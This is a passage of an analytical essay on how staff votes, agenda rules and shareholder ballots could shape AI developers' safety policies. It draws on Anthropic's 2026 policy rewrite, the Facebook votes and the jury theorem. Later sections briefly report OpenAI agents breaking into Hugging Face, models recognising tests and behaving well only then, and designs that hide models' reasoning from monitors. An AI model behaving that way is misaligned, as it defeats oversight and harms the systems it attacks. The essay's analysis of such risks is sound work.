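In a rewrite of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its protections could not keep up with them. It would now delay only under narrower conditions, and not when it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It argued mainly that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that the science of testing had not produced clear answers about when a model becomes dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry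 should do.

In the model, Anthropic's main argument is a claim about $r$, the share of the risk avoided by a pause that rivals put back. If rivals put back all of it, $r$ is 1 and a pause doesn't reduce the total risk, so everyone's favourite level of caution is 0, including that of a voter who takes the harm three times as seriously as the public. If a pause hands the lead to a reckless rival, $r$ is above 1 and caution does harm. The argument is strong if its estimate of $r$ is right, but nobody has measured $r$.

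There are also reasons to think $r$ is lower. Delaying a model by three months gives others three more months to prepare, even if a rival then catches up. Rivals also sometimes copy caution instead of exploiting it. After Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within about eight months. If such copying adds a fifth to the avoided risk, $r$ is −0.2 and the public's favourite level rises from 50 to 60. Anyone who profits from speed has a reason to believe that $r$ is high, and that applies to staff with shares as much as to the executives who rewrote the policy.

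The same reasoning explains why someone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" might vote against slowing her own company. Suppose policy is at 40 and rivals would add back half of any risk her company avoided by acting alone. With the same opinion of the danger in both cases, she wants 60 if everyone slows down together and 30 if her company acts alone. She votes for a joint rule of 55 because it is closer to 60 than the current 40 is, but against her company moving to 55 alone because that is further from 30 than 40 is.

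If two companies with staff like her vote separately, both end up at 30, although both groups of staff would rather have both companies at 60. Staff votes could solve this problem only if both companies held them and each vote depended on the other.

Slowing alone may also have a higher cost, because customers who cannot get a new model from one company can buy it from another. If slowing alone doubled $c$ as well as making $r$ 0.5, the worried employee's favourite policy would fall from 60 to 15, well below the policy most of the public would want for the industry. Companies would keep more of those customers by slowing together, but they might need a government's help to arrange this because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell.

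In September 2026, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company might slow down alongside its rivals, but that some of them might not agree. Pachocki, by then chief scientist, wrote that companies should be "coordinating to slow down future development as needed", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Neither offered to slow the whole company down regardless of what rivals did. But OpenAI had already slowed parts of its development and paused some internal training over safety concerns, according to The Business Times. So it was willing to act alone on particular hazards, where the danger may have been to its own systems and reputation and slowing down would help even if rivals did not.

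A partial agreement can win votes that a lone slowdown would lose, so Altman's doubt about whether everyone would join is less of an obstacle than it may seem. If enough developers joined to reduce $r$ from 0.5 to 0.25, the worried employee's favourite would rise from 30 to 45 and the public's from 25 to 37.5.

The policy the public prefers also changes with $r$, so a fair comparison has to make the same assumption about rivals for staff and public. In the model, the public wants every company to move to 50, but a company that moved there alone would go further than the public wanted. Inquire's question about the global race comes closest to testing this, and most voters in Iowa and Ohio still chose safety rules. But the question was about countries and government rules, and someone who accepts a national disadvantage may see less point in a single company's sacrifice.

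A company could ask staff on the same ballot how long they would hold back a model if no rival did the same, and how long if named rivals made the same commitment. A majority for holding the model back in the second case could authorise management to sign a conditional promise, which would take effect only when those rivals had also signed and would lapse if one of them broke it.

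## How voting rules and control of the agenda change the result

Few company ballots would meet all the conditions of the median-voter theorem, such as options that fall on a single scale, full turnout and a right for anyone to propose an option. When a condition isn't met, the same staff opinions can produce very different safety policies, depending on who writes the options, what happens if a proposal fails and how many people have to take part.

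### Cycles when issues are linked

Suppose a company has equal numbers of safety researchers, engineers and salespeople. They are considering more spending on safety, faster releases and military contracts. The table shows how many points each change is worth to each group.

| Change | Safety researchers | Engineers | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety spending | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| Faster releases | −2 | +3 | −1 |
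| Military contracts | −1 | −2 | +3 |

If staff vote on the changes one at a time, each one fails because only one group favours it. But any two of them win a majority if staff vote on them as a package. For example, more safety spending combined with faster releases is worth 1 point to the researchers and 2 to the engineers, and together these two groups outvote the salespeople.

The salespeople lose 3 points under that deal, but they can break it up by offering the researchers more safety spending with military contracts instead of faster releases. This package is worth 2 to the researchers and 1 to the salespeople, so both groups switch. The engineers now lose 3, so they can offer the salespeople faster releases with military contracts, which is worth 2 to the salespeople and 1 to the engineers. The researchers then lose 3, and they can win the engineers back with the original deal. Every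 package loses to another one, so the voting could repeat this cycle for ever.

As in any cycle, the order of the votes decides which package wins. If management wants the package with faster releases and military contracts, it can first hold a vote between the two packages that include safety spending. The one with military contracts wins that vote, then loses to management's preferred package. With a different order, management could get either of the other packages.

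The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when a vote covers two or more issues, a chain of majority votes can normally lead from any policy to any other. The exception is when the voters' favourite policies balance exactly around one point. He assumed that each issue has a continuous scale and that voters like a policy less the further it lies from their favourite.

The chain can even lead to a policy that every voter likes less than the one they started with. Suppose Ana wants 20 out of 100 on safety spending and 20 on release speed, Ben wants 80 and 20, and Cleo wants 50 and 80. The table shows three votes and how far each policy is from each person's favourite.

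| Safety spending, release speed | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who votes for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40 (present policy) | 36 | 36 | 40 | |
| 20, 55 | 35 | 69 | 39 | Ana and Cleo |
| 85, 85 | 92 | 65 | 35 | Ben and Cleo |
| 100, 60 | 89 | 45 | 54 | Ana and Ben |

Two of the three approved every step, yet all three end up further from what they want.

McKelvey's theorem describes what an agenda-setter could do, but most companies would not drift like this. The agenda-setter would have to know everyone's preferences, and the voters would have to vote honestly at each step, without thinking ahead. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the American Political Science Review, reports that much of the earlier theory gave an agenda-setter almost complete control when people vote honestly and far less when they vote strategically. But that theory covered only one type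 of agenda. When the article includes every type that common parliamentary practice permits, the agenda-setter has more influence, even over strategic voters.

Among the three groups of staff, thinking ahead can defeat management's plan under one order of votes but not another. Suppose management wants more safety spending with military contracts. It holds a first vote between the other two packages and saves its own for the final. If everyone votes honestly, management's package wins, which leaves the engineers on −3. But if the engineers foresee this and back faster releases with military contracts in the first vote, that package wins and then beats management's, which leaves them on 1. Management can respond by putting its package against faster releases with military contracts in the first vote and saving safety spending with faster releases for the final. Voters who think ahead now choose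 management's package, because faster releases with military contracts would lose the final.

A company can avoid most of this by holding a separate vote on each issue, as long as a voter's view on one issue does not depend on the others. In the example, staff would then reject every change. If the public wants more safety spending but neither faster releases nor military contracts, separate votes match the public on two of the three issues. That is as good as the best package, and it rules out the one that goes against the public on all three.

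### A single proposal, take it or leave it

An agenda-setter can also gain a lot from a single vote on one issue, without a cycle. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local referendums on public spending. A typical agenda-setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget. He makes one proposal, and if voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance. Voters can therefore choose only between his proposal and the fallback, and the budget they most prefer may never be on the ballot.

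At an AI developer, management may want less caution than staff do, so the model works in the opposite direction. Suppose the median employee wants caution of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and management wants 15. Let $m$ be the median employee's favourite and $q$ the fallback. She accepts any proposal at least as close to $m$ as $q$ is, which means anything between $q$ and $2m-q$. Management chooses the point in that range closest to 15. (Like Romer and Rosenthal, the table assumes that a voter who is indifferent says yes.)

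| Policy if staff say no | What the median employee accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 70 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 30 |
| 40 | only 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 30 to 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 to 60 | 20 |

If rejecting management's proposal would leave policy at 10, management can pass its preferred policy of 15, because the median employee finds 15 slightly better than 10. If rejection would leave a strict pledge of 60 in force, management can still get about 20. The median employee prefers 40, so she finds 20 about as acceptable as 60.

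A strict pledge can therefore protect staff less well than a moderate one. With a fallback of 30, management can't persuade a majority to go lower, so the result is 10 points closer to what the median employee wants than under the pledge of 60. Romer and Rosenthal found the same paradox in school finance. Voters can be better off if the superintendent can levy some tax without their approval, because he then can't threaten them with having no schools.

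Suppose Anthropic's staff had voted on the February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, and most of them had thought the old promise to stop training was unworkable. Management could then have won approval for a much weaker policy than staff wanted by letting them choose only between that policy and the old one.

The fallback can matter more than who can vote. Suppose a company with a fallback of 10 extends the vote to a more cautious group, raising the median from 40 to 50. The result stays at 15. If the company instead keeps the same voters and raises the fallback to 30, the result doubles to 30. Widening the electorate has a large effect only when the fallback is already high. With a fallback of 60, for example, raising the median from 40 to 50 moves the result from 20 to 40.

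In a 1978 article, Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test of the model in Oregon. The amount a school board there could levy without a vote was based on its district's 1916 spending and grew by 6 per cent a year. If the model is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should later spend more than similar districts that spent a lot, because their voters face a worse fallback. If competition between proposals leads to the median voter's favourite, the 1916 figure should make no difference. The article has no results from the test.

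Management also takes a risk when it doesn't know exactly what staff want. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to uncertain turnout and repeated elections. In the example, if the fallback is 60 and the true median is 42, staff accept nothing below 24, so an offer of 20 fails and leaves management with the pledge of 60. A careful management would therefore offer somewhat more than 20. If the fallback is 10, the risk is small, because an offer of 15 passes as long as the median is above 12.5.

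If staff could make their own proposals, they would avoid this problem entirely, because someone would propose 40, which beats every alternative. A company that wants to keep control of the wording could at least hold a first vote among several levels of caution.

### Turnout, quorums and supermajorities

Anthony Downs pointed out in 1957 that a single vote hardly ever decides an election, so people have little reason to spend time on voting or on studying the options. Those who vote anyway tend to care a great deal. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees mildly prefer an early release and 400 strongly prefer more testing. If a fifth of the first group and three-fifths of the second vote, testing wins 240 to 120. Low turnout gives weight to strong feelings, but crudely, since it also favours people with free time and those whose bonus depends on the result.

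A quorum is the minimum turnout needed for a valid result. It prevents a small group from deciding for everyone, but it can also let the losing side void the result by not voting. Suppose the same company requires 400 voters, and 270 employees plan to vote for testing and 180 for the early release. If everyone votes, testing wins, but if 60 supporters of the early release stay home, only 390 people vote and the result is void. A better rule would require a proposal to win the support of a minimum share of all staff, for example a quarter. The 270 votes would then be enough, and the other side would gain nothing by staying home.

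The rule for what happens when a ballot misses its quorum matters as much as the size of the quorum. Low turnout protects existing safety commitments if the old policy stays in force, but if the decision then falls to management, it can choose the policy it wants.

Supermajority rules also protect the present policy, whatever it is. If nine employees want caution levels of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and anyone can propose a change, simple majority rule leads to the median of 40. If a change needs six votes, any policy from 30 to 50 is stuck, because only five employees want less caution than 50 and only five want more than 30. If the public wants 60, the six-vote rule helps when policy is at 50, because it stops staff from lowering it to 40, but hurts when policy is at 30, because it stops them from raising it to 40.

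A company could require six votes to loosen a rule but only five to tighten it. A policy at 30 would then rise to 40, but a policy at 50 could not fall. This would also limit management's power over the agenda. If the fallback is 60, management has to win over the employee who wants 50, and she accepts nothing below 40. If five votes were enough to loosen the rule, management could get 20. The drawback is that staff would need six votes to drop a test that turned out to be useless, and if they foresee this, they may hesitate to adopt new tests at all.

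### The Facebook votes

In April 2009, after users protested against new terms of service, Facebook asked them to choose between its old governing documents and two new ones, the Facebook Principles and the Statement of Rights and Responsibilities. The result would bind the company only if 30 per cent of its roughly 200 million active users voted. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* put this threshold at 60 million voters.

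Just over 600,000 people voted. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that this was 0.32 per cent of users, and that about 75 per cent of voters chose the new documents. Facebook decided to adopt the documents despite the low turnout, subject to an outside audit of the count. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* added that the company would consider a lower turnout threshold for future votes.

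Facebook held another vote in June 2012, when it was under pressure from the privacy group Europe v. Facebook. Its last vote ran from 3 to 10 December that year. The result would still be binding only if 30 per cent of users voted, which now meant about 300 million people because Facebook had more than a billion users. According to Silicon Republic's *Facebook site governance vote closes, announcement on changes to follow* (2012), users could either keep the existing documents or accept all the proposed changes. Those changes would abolish user votes and, as *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) explained, let Facebook combine its data with data from Instagram, which it had recently bought, for advertising.

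Facebook emailed its users and put notices in their news feeds about the vote on its proposed changes, which would end users' right to vote. *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (ABC News, 2012) reported 589,141 votes for the existing documents and 79,731 for the changes. Of the 668,872 votes cast, 88 per cent opposed the changes, but turnout was below 0.07 per cent. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), Schrage, Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy, announced that the result was only advisory and that the changes would take effect that day.

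| | April 2009 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | about 200 million | over 1 billion |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | about 60 million | about 300 million |
| Votes cast | over 600,000 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.32% | under 0.07% |
| Result | about 75% for Facebook's new text | 88% against Facebook's new text |
| Outcome | Facebook adopted its new text | Facebook adopted its new text |

The number of voters hardly changed between the two votes, while the number required grew fivefold. A threshold set as a share of all users gets harder to reach as a service spreads to people who use it casually. Both turnouts were so far below the 30 per cent threshold that they would also have missed a threshold of 3 per cent.

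Facebook waived the turnout threshold when voters agreed with the company and applied it when they did not. Neither decision broke the rules, because the company could decide for itself whenever a vote missed the threshold. Some researchers had called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre" for this kind of reason. In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit group, objected that 30 per cent turnout within a week was hard to reach, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*.

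Low turnout may mean that most users did not care, but the rules also gave those who did care little reason to vote. The documents were long, one vote among hundreds of millions could not change the result, and anyone who expected turnout to miss the threshold could see that even a landslide would not bind the company. The December ballot also combined ending user votes with the changes on data, so users who wanted to keep the votes but didn't mind the use of Instagram data could not express both views.

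We can't tell whether the changes took Facebook further from what its users wanted, because the 589,141 people who voted against them chose to take part and may have differed greatly from other users. Facebook would have learned more about its users' wishes from a random sample of a few thousand than it did from the 668,872 votes. An AI developer could have the same problem if it let all its users vote on safety policy under similar rules.

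Schrage said the week of public comments before the vote had more influence than the vote itself. In response to comments and talks with regulators, Facebook clarified its text on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies. Management was willing to make those changes, but it still abolished voting.

### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of several large AI developers already vote on shareholder proposals about AI, most of which are requests for a report from the board. The most common recent proposal is about how the company oversees the data it uses to train AI. None of the proposals below is a request to test models for longer or to delay a release, so the votes measure support for caution only indirectly.

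Alphabet's founders decide every contested shareholder vote. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry none. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, reports that Class B shares make up 6.9 per cent of all shares but carry 58.9 per cent of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7 per cent of the votes. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which give them no vote.

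All ten shareholder proposals failed at the meeting of 5 June 2026. The proposal on AI data received 12.2 per cent, nearly the same as its 12.3 per cent in 2025. A request for a report on AI-generated misinformation received 9.3 per cent. A proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's duties received 3.7 per cent, and a request for a report on AI's water use received 1.5 per cent.

Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes results by share class, but the effect of the extra votes is easy to estimate if we assume that every Class B holder voted with the board. Let $F$ be the votes in favour, $N$ all the votes on the proposal including abstentions, and $B$ the number of Class B shares at the meeting. If each Class B share had one vote instead of ten, support would be

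$$\frac{F}{N-9B}.$$

Without Class B, the share in favour is $F/(N-10B)$. For the data proposal at Alphabet, $F$ is 1,511 million, $N$ is 12,370 million and $B$ is 836 million, which gives 31 per cent with equal votes and 38 per cent without Class B. The table shows the same calculations for Meta, using the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) for its meeting of 27 May.

| Proposal in 2026 | Official result | One vote per voting share | Without Class B |
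|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on AI data | 12% | 31% | 38% |
| Alphabet: report on AI misinformation | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| Meta: report on AI data | 10% | 27% | 33% |
| Meta: data protection review of AI chatbots | 7% | 17% | 21% |
| Alphabet: equal votes for all voting shares | 31% | 79% | 96% |
| Meta: end the dual-class structure | 26% | 70% | 85% |

The founders' extra votes cut recorded support for the AI proposals to between a third and a half of what it would have been with equal votes, but the proposals would have failed anyway. The extra votes did change the outcome when shareholders voted on the voting system itself. Outside shareholders cast only about 32 per cent of the votes counted at Alphabet and 31 per cent at Meta, so no proposal that Class B holders oppose can pass, even if everyone else supports it. A proposal for Meta to publish results by share class from 2027,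 which would have replaced these estimates with exact figures, received 20 per cent of the vote. With equal votes, it would have received an estimated 53 per cent.

Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, so their results show how such proposals do without founders' extra votes. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2025, the AI data proposal received 13.4 per cent of the vote, according to Microsoft (2025). A proposal for a report on the use of AI in oil and gas production received 8.7 per cent, and one on censorship by generative AI received 0.7 per cent. Two proposals on human rights received much more, 26 and 27 per cent. GeekWire connected them with protests that summer over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology. Shareholders seemed more willing to oppose the board over what customers do with the company's products than over training data.

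Amazon's shareholders rejected all eight outside proposals in 2025, including two on AI, according to Profit's *Amazon shareholders reject all outside proposals at annual meeting*. The PRI, an investor network that keeps a database of proposals, records 10.8 per cent support for a proposal on AI training data, probably at that meeting. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice led a proposal asking the company to report how it would meet its climate commitments while building data centres for AI. It won more support, 23.2 per cent, according to ICCR's *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025). Staff who own voting shares can put a question on the ballot that management would rather avoid, but investors decide the result.

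Support of 10 to 13 per cent at Microsoft and Amazon is well below the 33 to 38 per cent estimated for outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet. Investors may feel freer to protest where they can't win, or the companies may have different shareholders. On either figure, most investors voted against even asking for a report. Giving all shares equal votes would therefore be unlikely to lead to stricter AI policies unless investors also changed their minds. Many supporters were also thinking of profit. PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* lists lower regulatory risk and an advantage with consumers among the reasons to support the proposal.

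A proposal can also influence a company without passing. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal on the audit committee's duties. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the one case in which a proposal influenced the company. The only evidence is that the committee was created before the vote, so Alphabet may have had other reasons to create it.

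Shareholders may soon lose much of their power over the agenda. Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals on their ballots. Companies that wanted to leave one out used to ask the SEC's staff whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most of these requests for the coming season, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The PRI's database lists *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, a proposal asking Amazon to report on whether its sale and use of AI matched its own principles, as "omitted". Some investors campaigned against the re-election of an Amazon director, Patricia Stonesifer, over proposals that the company had left out. She and every other nominee won a majority in May 2026, and Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts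 AI, AWS growth* reported that all the shareholder proposals on the ballot failed.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), state law and each company's documents would determine which proposals reach the ballot. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026), that proposals cost companies a good deal and seldom win a majority. In late November, A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) expected a court challenge if the SEC went ahead. Without the rule, shareholders could still ask other investors for votes at their own expense, but a group like Amazon's climate employees would find it much harder to put a question to those investors.

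## What staff know that the public does not

Employees of an AI developer can learn of a danger months before anyone outside the company does. People answering a poll have not used the models they are asked about or read the tests, so a staff vote might serve the public better than a poll, even if staff want different things. Whether it does depends on how many employees have the information and whether they all make the same mistakes. It also depends on the question, because employees can know how dangerous a model is without knowing how much danger other people should have to accept.

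### Who sees the evidence first

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. If this account is accurate, a public poll taken that June could not have reflected the problem, because the public had not heard of it. A staff vote could have, but only if the two employees had told enough of their colleagues.

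Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, claim the same advantage for their whole profession, writing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras argues for worker power at AI companies partly on the grounds that insiders learn things much sooner than outsiders (Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*).

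Only some staff know more than the public. OpenAI closely guards the internal designs of its models, and a recruiter or salesperson there may know little more about them than a newspaper reader does. Even researchers can see little of how a customer uses a model on a closed network. Researchers who resigned from Google DeepMind over military contracts said that Google could see little of how the Pentagon used its models in classified settings, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Staff can also be wrong about their own company's plans. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left in June 2026, wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, but it then signed one.

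### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority on a question of fact in 1785. Suppose a model is either dangerous or safe, and each of three employees has a 0.6 probability of judging it correctly, independently of the others. All three are right with probability $0.6^3=0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.432$. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for each employee alone.

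For any odd number $n$ of voters, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With $p$ still at 0.6, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time with 11 voters and 98 per cent with 101. On average about 61 of the 101 are right, and that number falls below 51 only when unusually many voters are mistaken.

The theorem also implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 2 per cent. If a company's staff tend to misjudge a certain kind of danger, it would therefore do better to ask one employee at random than to hold a vote, and better still to toss a coin, which would be right half the time.

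Under the theorem, a large group can be as accurate as a smaller, better-informed one. If 10,001 members of the public are each right 51 per cent of the time, their majority is also right about 98 per cent of the time. But the public probably would not reach even 51 per cent on a model that nobody outside the company has examined. Most people would also rely on the same few news reports, so their judgements would not be independent.

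### When everyone makes the same mistake

Staff can also all be wrong in the same way, because their judgements of a new model depend largely on the same test results. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, Balesni was one of the first researchers to notice that models had begun to recognise when they were being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, everyone who reads the results will think it safer than it is.

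Suppose a company's test report is sound 80 per cent of the time and misleading the rest. An employee who reads it judges the model correctly 70 per cent of the time when it is sound and 20 per cent of the time when it is misleading. Overall she is right 60 per cent of the time, as before. But the majority in a large group is now right almost only when the report is sound, so its accuracy can't rise much above 80 per cent, however many people vote.

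| How often each voter is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, independently | 75% | 98% |
| 60%, all relying on one report | 74% | 80% |
| 40%, independently | 25% | 2% |

If voters all rely on the same test, adding a different kind of test would improve the results far more than adding another thousand voters. People who learned the same methods also tend to look for the same hazards, so a company that hires mostly from a few research groups may get few independent opinions even from a large vote.

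Incentives can do more damage because they push everyone's mistakes in one direction. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, and employees who would profit from a release recognise a safe model 80 per cent of the time but a dangerous one only 45 per cent of the time. Each employee is right 62.5 per cent of the time, which seems to meet the theorem's condition. Yet a majority vote of 101 such employees would catch only about 16 per cent of the dangerous models, compared with 45 per cent for one employee deciding alone.

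The company could recover most of what these voters know by changing how many objections it takes to delay a release. About 45 of the 101 would vote "dangerous" when a model is dangerous, and about 20 when it is safe. A threshold of 34 objections would therefore delay about 99 per cent of the dangerous models and hardly any of the safe ones. To choose that threshold, though, the company would have to know how biased its voters are, which means recording votes and comparing them with what later happened.

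Discussion before a vote spreads knowledge, but it also makes voters' errors less independent. If two of 101 voters know the answer and the other 99 guess, the majority is right about 58 per cent of the time. If the two explain what they have seen, and each colleague then judges independently and is right with probability 0.6, the figure rises to about 99 per cent. But if the two are mistaken and persuasive, they may mislead the whole electorate. When only a few people know of a danger, as at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, the risk that they stay silent seems greater than the risk that they mislead their colleagues.

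### Questions of fact and questions of value

Condorcet's argument applies only when voters are judging a question that has a correct answer, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The question of how much of that risk is acceptable has no correct answer, or at least none that a laboratory test could reveal.

Let $q$ be the probability that releasing a model now causes a disaster, $D$ the harm that the disaster would do, and $C$ what people would lose from a delay that prevented it. Delay is the better choice if

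$$q>\frac{C}{D}.$$

Staff usually know more than the public about $q$, and may also know more about parts of $C$, such as how many hospitals are waiting for the product. But the ratio also depends on how someone weighs a death against a delayed cure, and on whether they would rather accept a small chance of catastrophe or a certain loss. An engineer may understand a test of biological knowledge far better than a nurse does, but that gives him no special authority to decide how much epidemic risk the nurse should live with.

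Two employees who read the same results and both put $q$ at 2 per cent can therefore vote differently. One who would accept a risk of 5 per cent will vote to release the model, while one who would accept only 1 per cent will vote to delay it. The ballot question "Is this model dangerous?" hides this difference, because each employee has to decide what counts as dangerous before answering. It also lets an employee's shares influence the answer without anyone noticing.

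A company could ask a representative sample of the public how much risk it would accept, and ask staff only to estimate the risk. If the public's limit were 1 per cent and the median staff estimate were 2 per cent, the company would delay the model, even if most staff would have released it. Using the median would also limit the influence of anyone who understated the risk to get the model released.

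This arrangement has difficulties too. Few people have a settled view on whether a 1 per cent risk is tolerable and a 2 per cent risk is not, and nobody can easily check a risk estimate for a disaster that has never happened. The arrangement would still use staff knowledge better than a single vote on release would. It could also move policy further from current polls but closer to what the public would want after seeing the same test results.

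### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic already asks some of its staff whether a new model could do the whole job of a junior researcher, which is a mostly factual question, and uses their answers in a safety decision. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that developers' safety policies commit them to check for abilities like this because a model that could do AI research might greatly speed up AI progress.

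At first the survey was one of many pieces of evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic included an "internal model use survey" in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the document it published about the models' abilities and tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included a similar survey alongside automated tests of tasks such as training a language model, forecasting time series and building a compiler.

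*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) reports that the survey for Claude Opus 4.5 asked whether the model "could completely automate a junior ML [machine learning] researcher". Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 could not fully automate an entry-level, entirely remote research role.

By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored so well on most of the automated tests that the results no longer showed their limits. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job, and argued from this that the overall risk of this model or a less capable one automating any kind of research and development was very low.

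METR found that one of the 16 survey respondents had never directly said that Opus 4.6 had less than a 50 per cent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR wrote its review assuming that Anthropic would correct its own report to make this clear. One missing answer out of 16 matters more here than in an ordinary opinion poll because the safety decision depends mostly on the survey.

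A survey of 16 people can easily miss the most useful answer. If one employee in ten had found a way to make the model do a junior researcher's whole job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19 per cent of the time. A majority count would also be misleading, because one employee with a working demonstration would prove that the model can do the job, whatever the other 15 believed. Follow-up interviews should include everyone who answers yes and some of those who answer no, because checking just the yes answers could only lower their number.

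Respondents may also have a reason to say no, since a yes could oblige their employer to take expensive precautions. Colleagues who use the same model for similar work are likely to overlook the same possibilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that staff who receive too many surveys stop answering them. It still suggests asking for more detail, such as how many hours a week AI tools save on each kind of task, and comparing safety teams with teams that make models more capable.

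Still, unlike most votes, the survey asks for a forecast about the next three months, which can be checked afterwards. Anthropic could then find out how often its staff are right and in which direction they err. If it published those results, outsiders could judge whether the jury theorem gives them any reason to trust a staff majority.

### "Right to Warn" and promises not to criticise

Outsiders can check what staff know only if staff are allowed to talk about it. In June 2024 the thirteen current and former employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter argued that, without effective government oversight, people like them were "among the few people who can hold" AI companies "accountable to the public". They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body.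 They also wanted protection for staff who went public after such reporting had failed.

OpenAI changed its terms for departing employees that May, just before the letter came out. Until then, those who refused to promise never to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Someone whose savings were mostly in those shares would have put most of her savings at risk by refusing.

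A similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work and that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, who had also resigned, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for legally protected disclosures, and that he had complained formally in September without result. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of staff then discussed the clause on an internal platform.

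Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later it said that contracts for new recruits no longer restricted criticism after they left, though existing contracts did not change. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns and its rules against retaliation. By 1 December the company was looking to amend the existing contracts as well, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

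Staff had asked for more than a promise. One employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* suspected that Google used a clause it could not enforce to intimidate people. Such a clause can deter employees from speaking even if Google never sues, because most will not pay a lawyer to find out what it means. Employees may still be able to vote in a secret ballot, but the clause makes it harder for former colleagues to warn them and for the public to learn why they voted as they did.

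### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made famous.

The dispute concerned who may discuss the design of OpenAI's models. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which lets researchers look for signs of bad behaviour. Balesni and Korbak feared that companies would move to designs that hide more of this reasoning, and Balesni argued for an industry-wide agreement to avoid them. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for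 the source of the leak.

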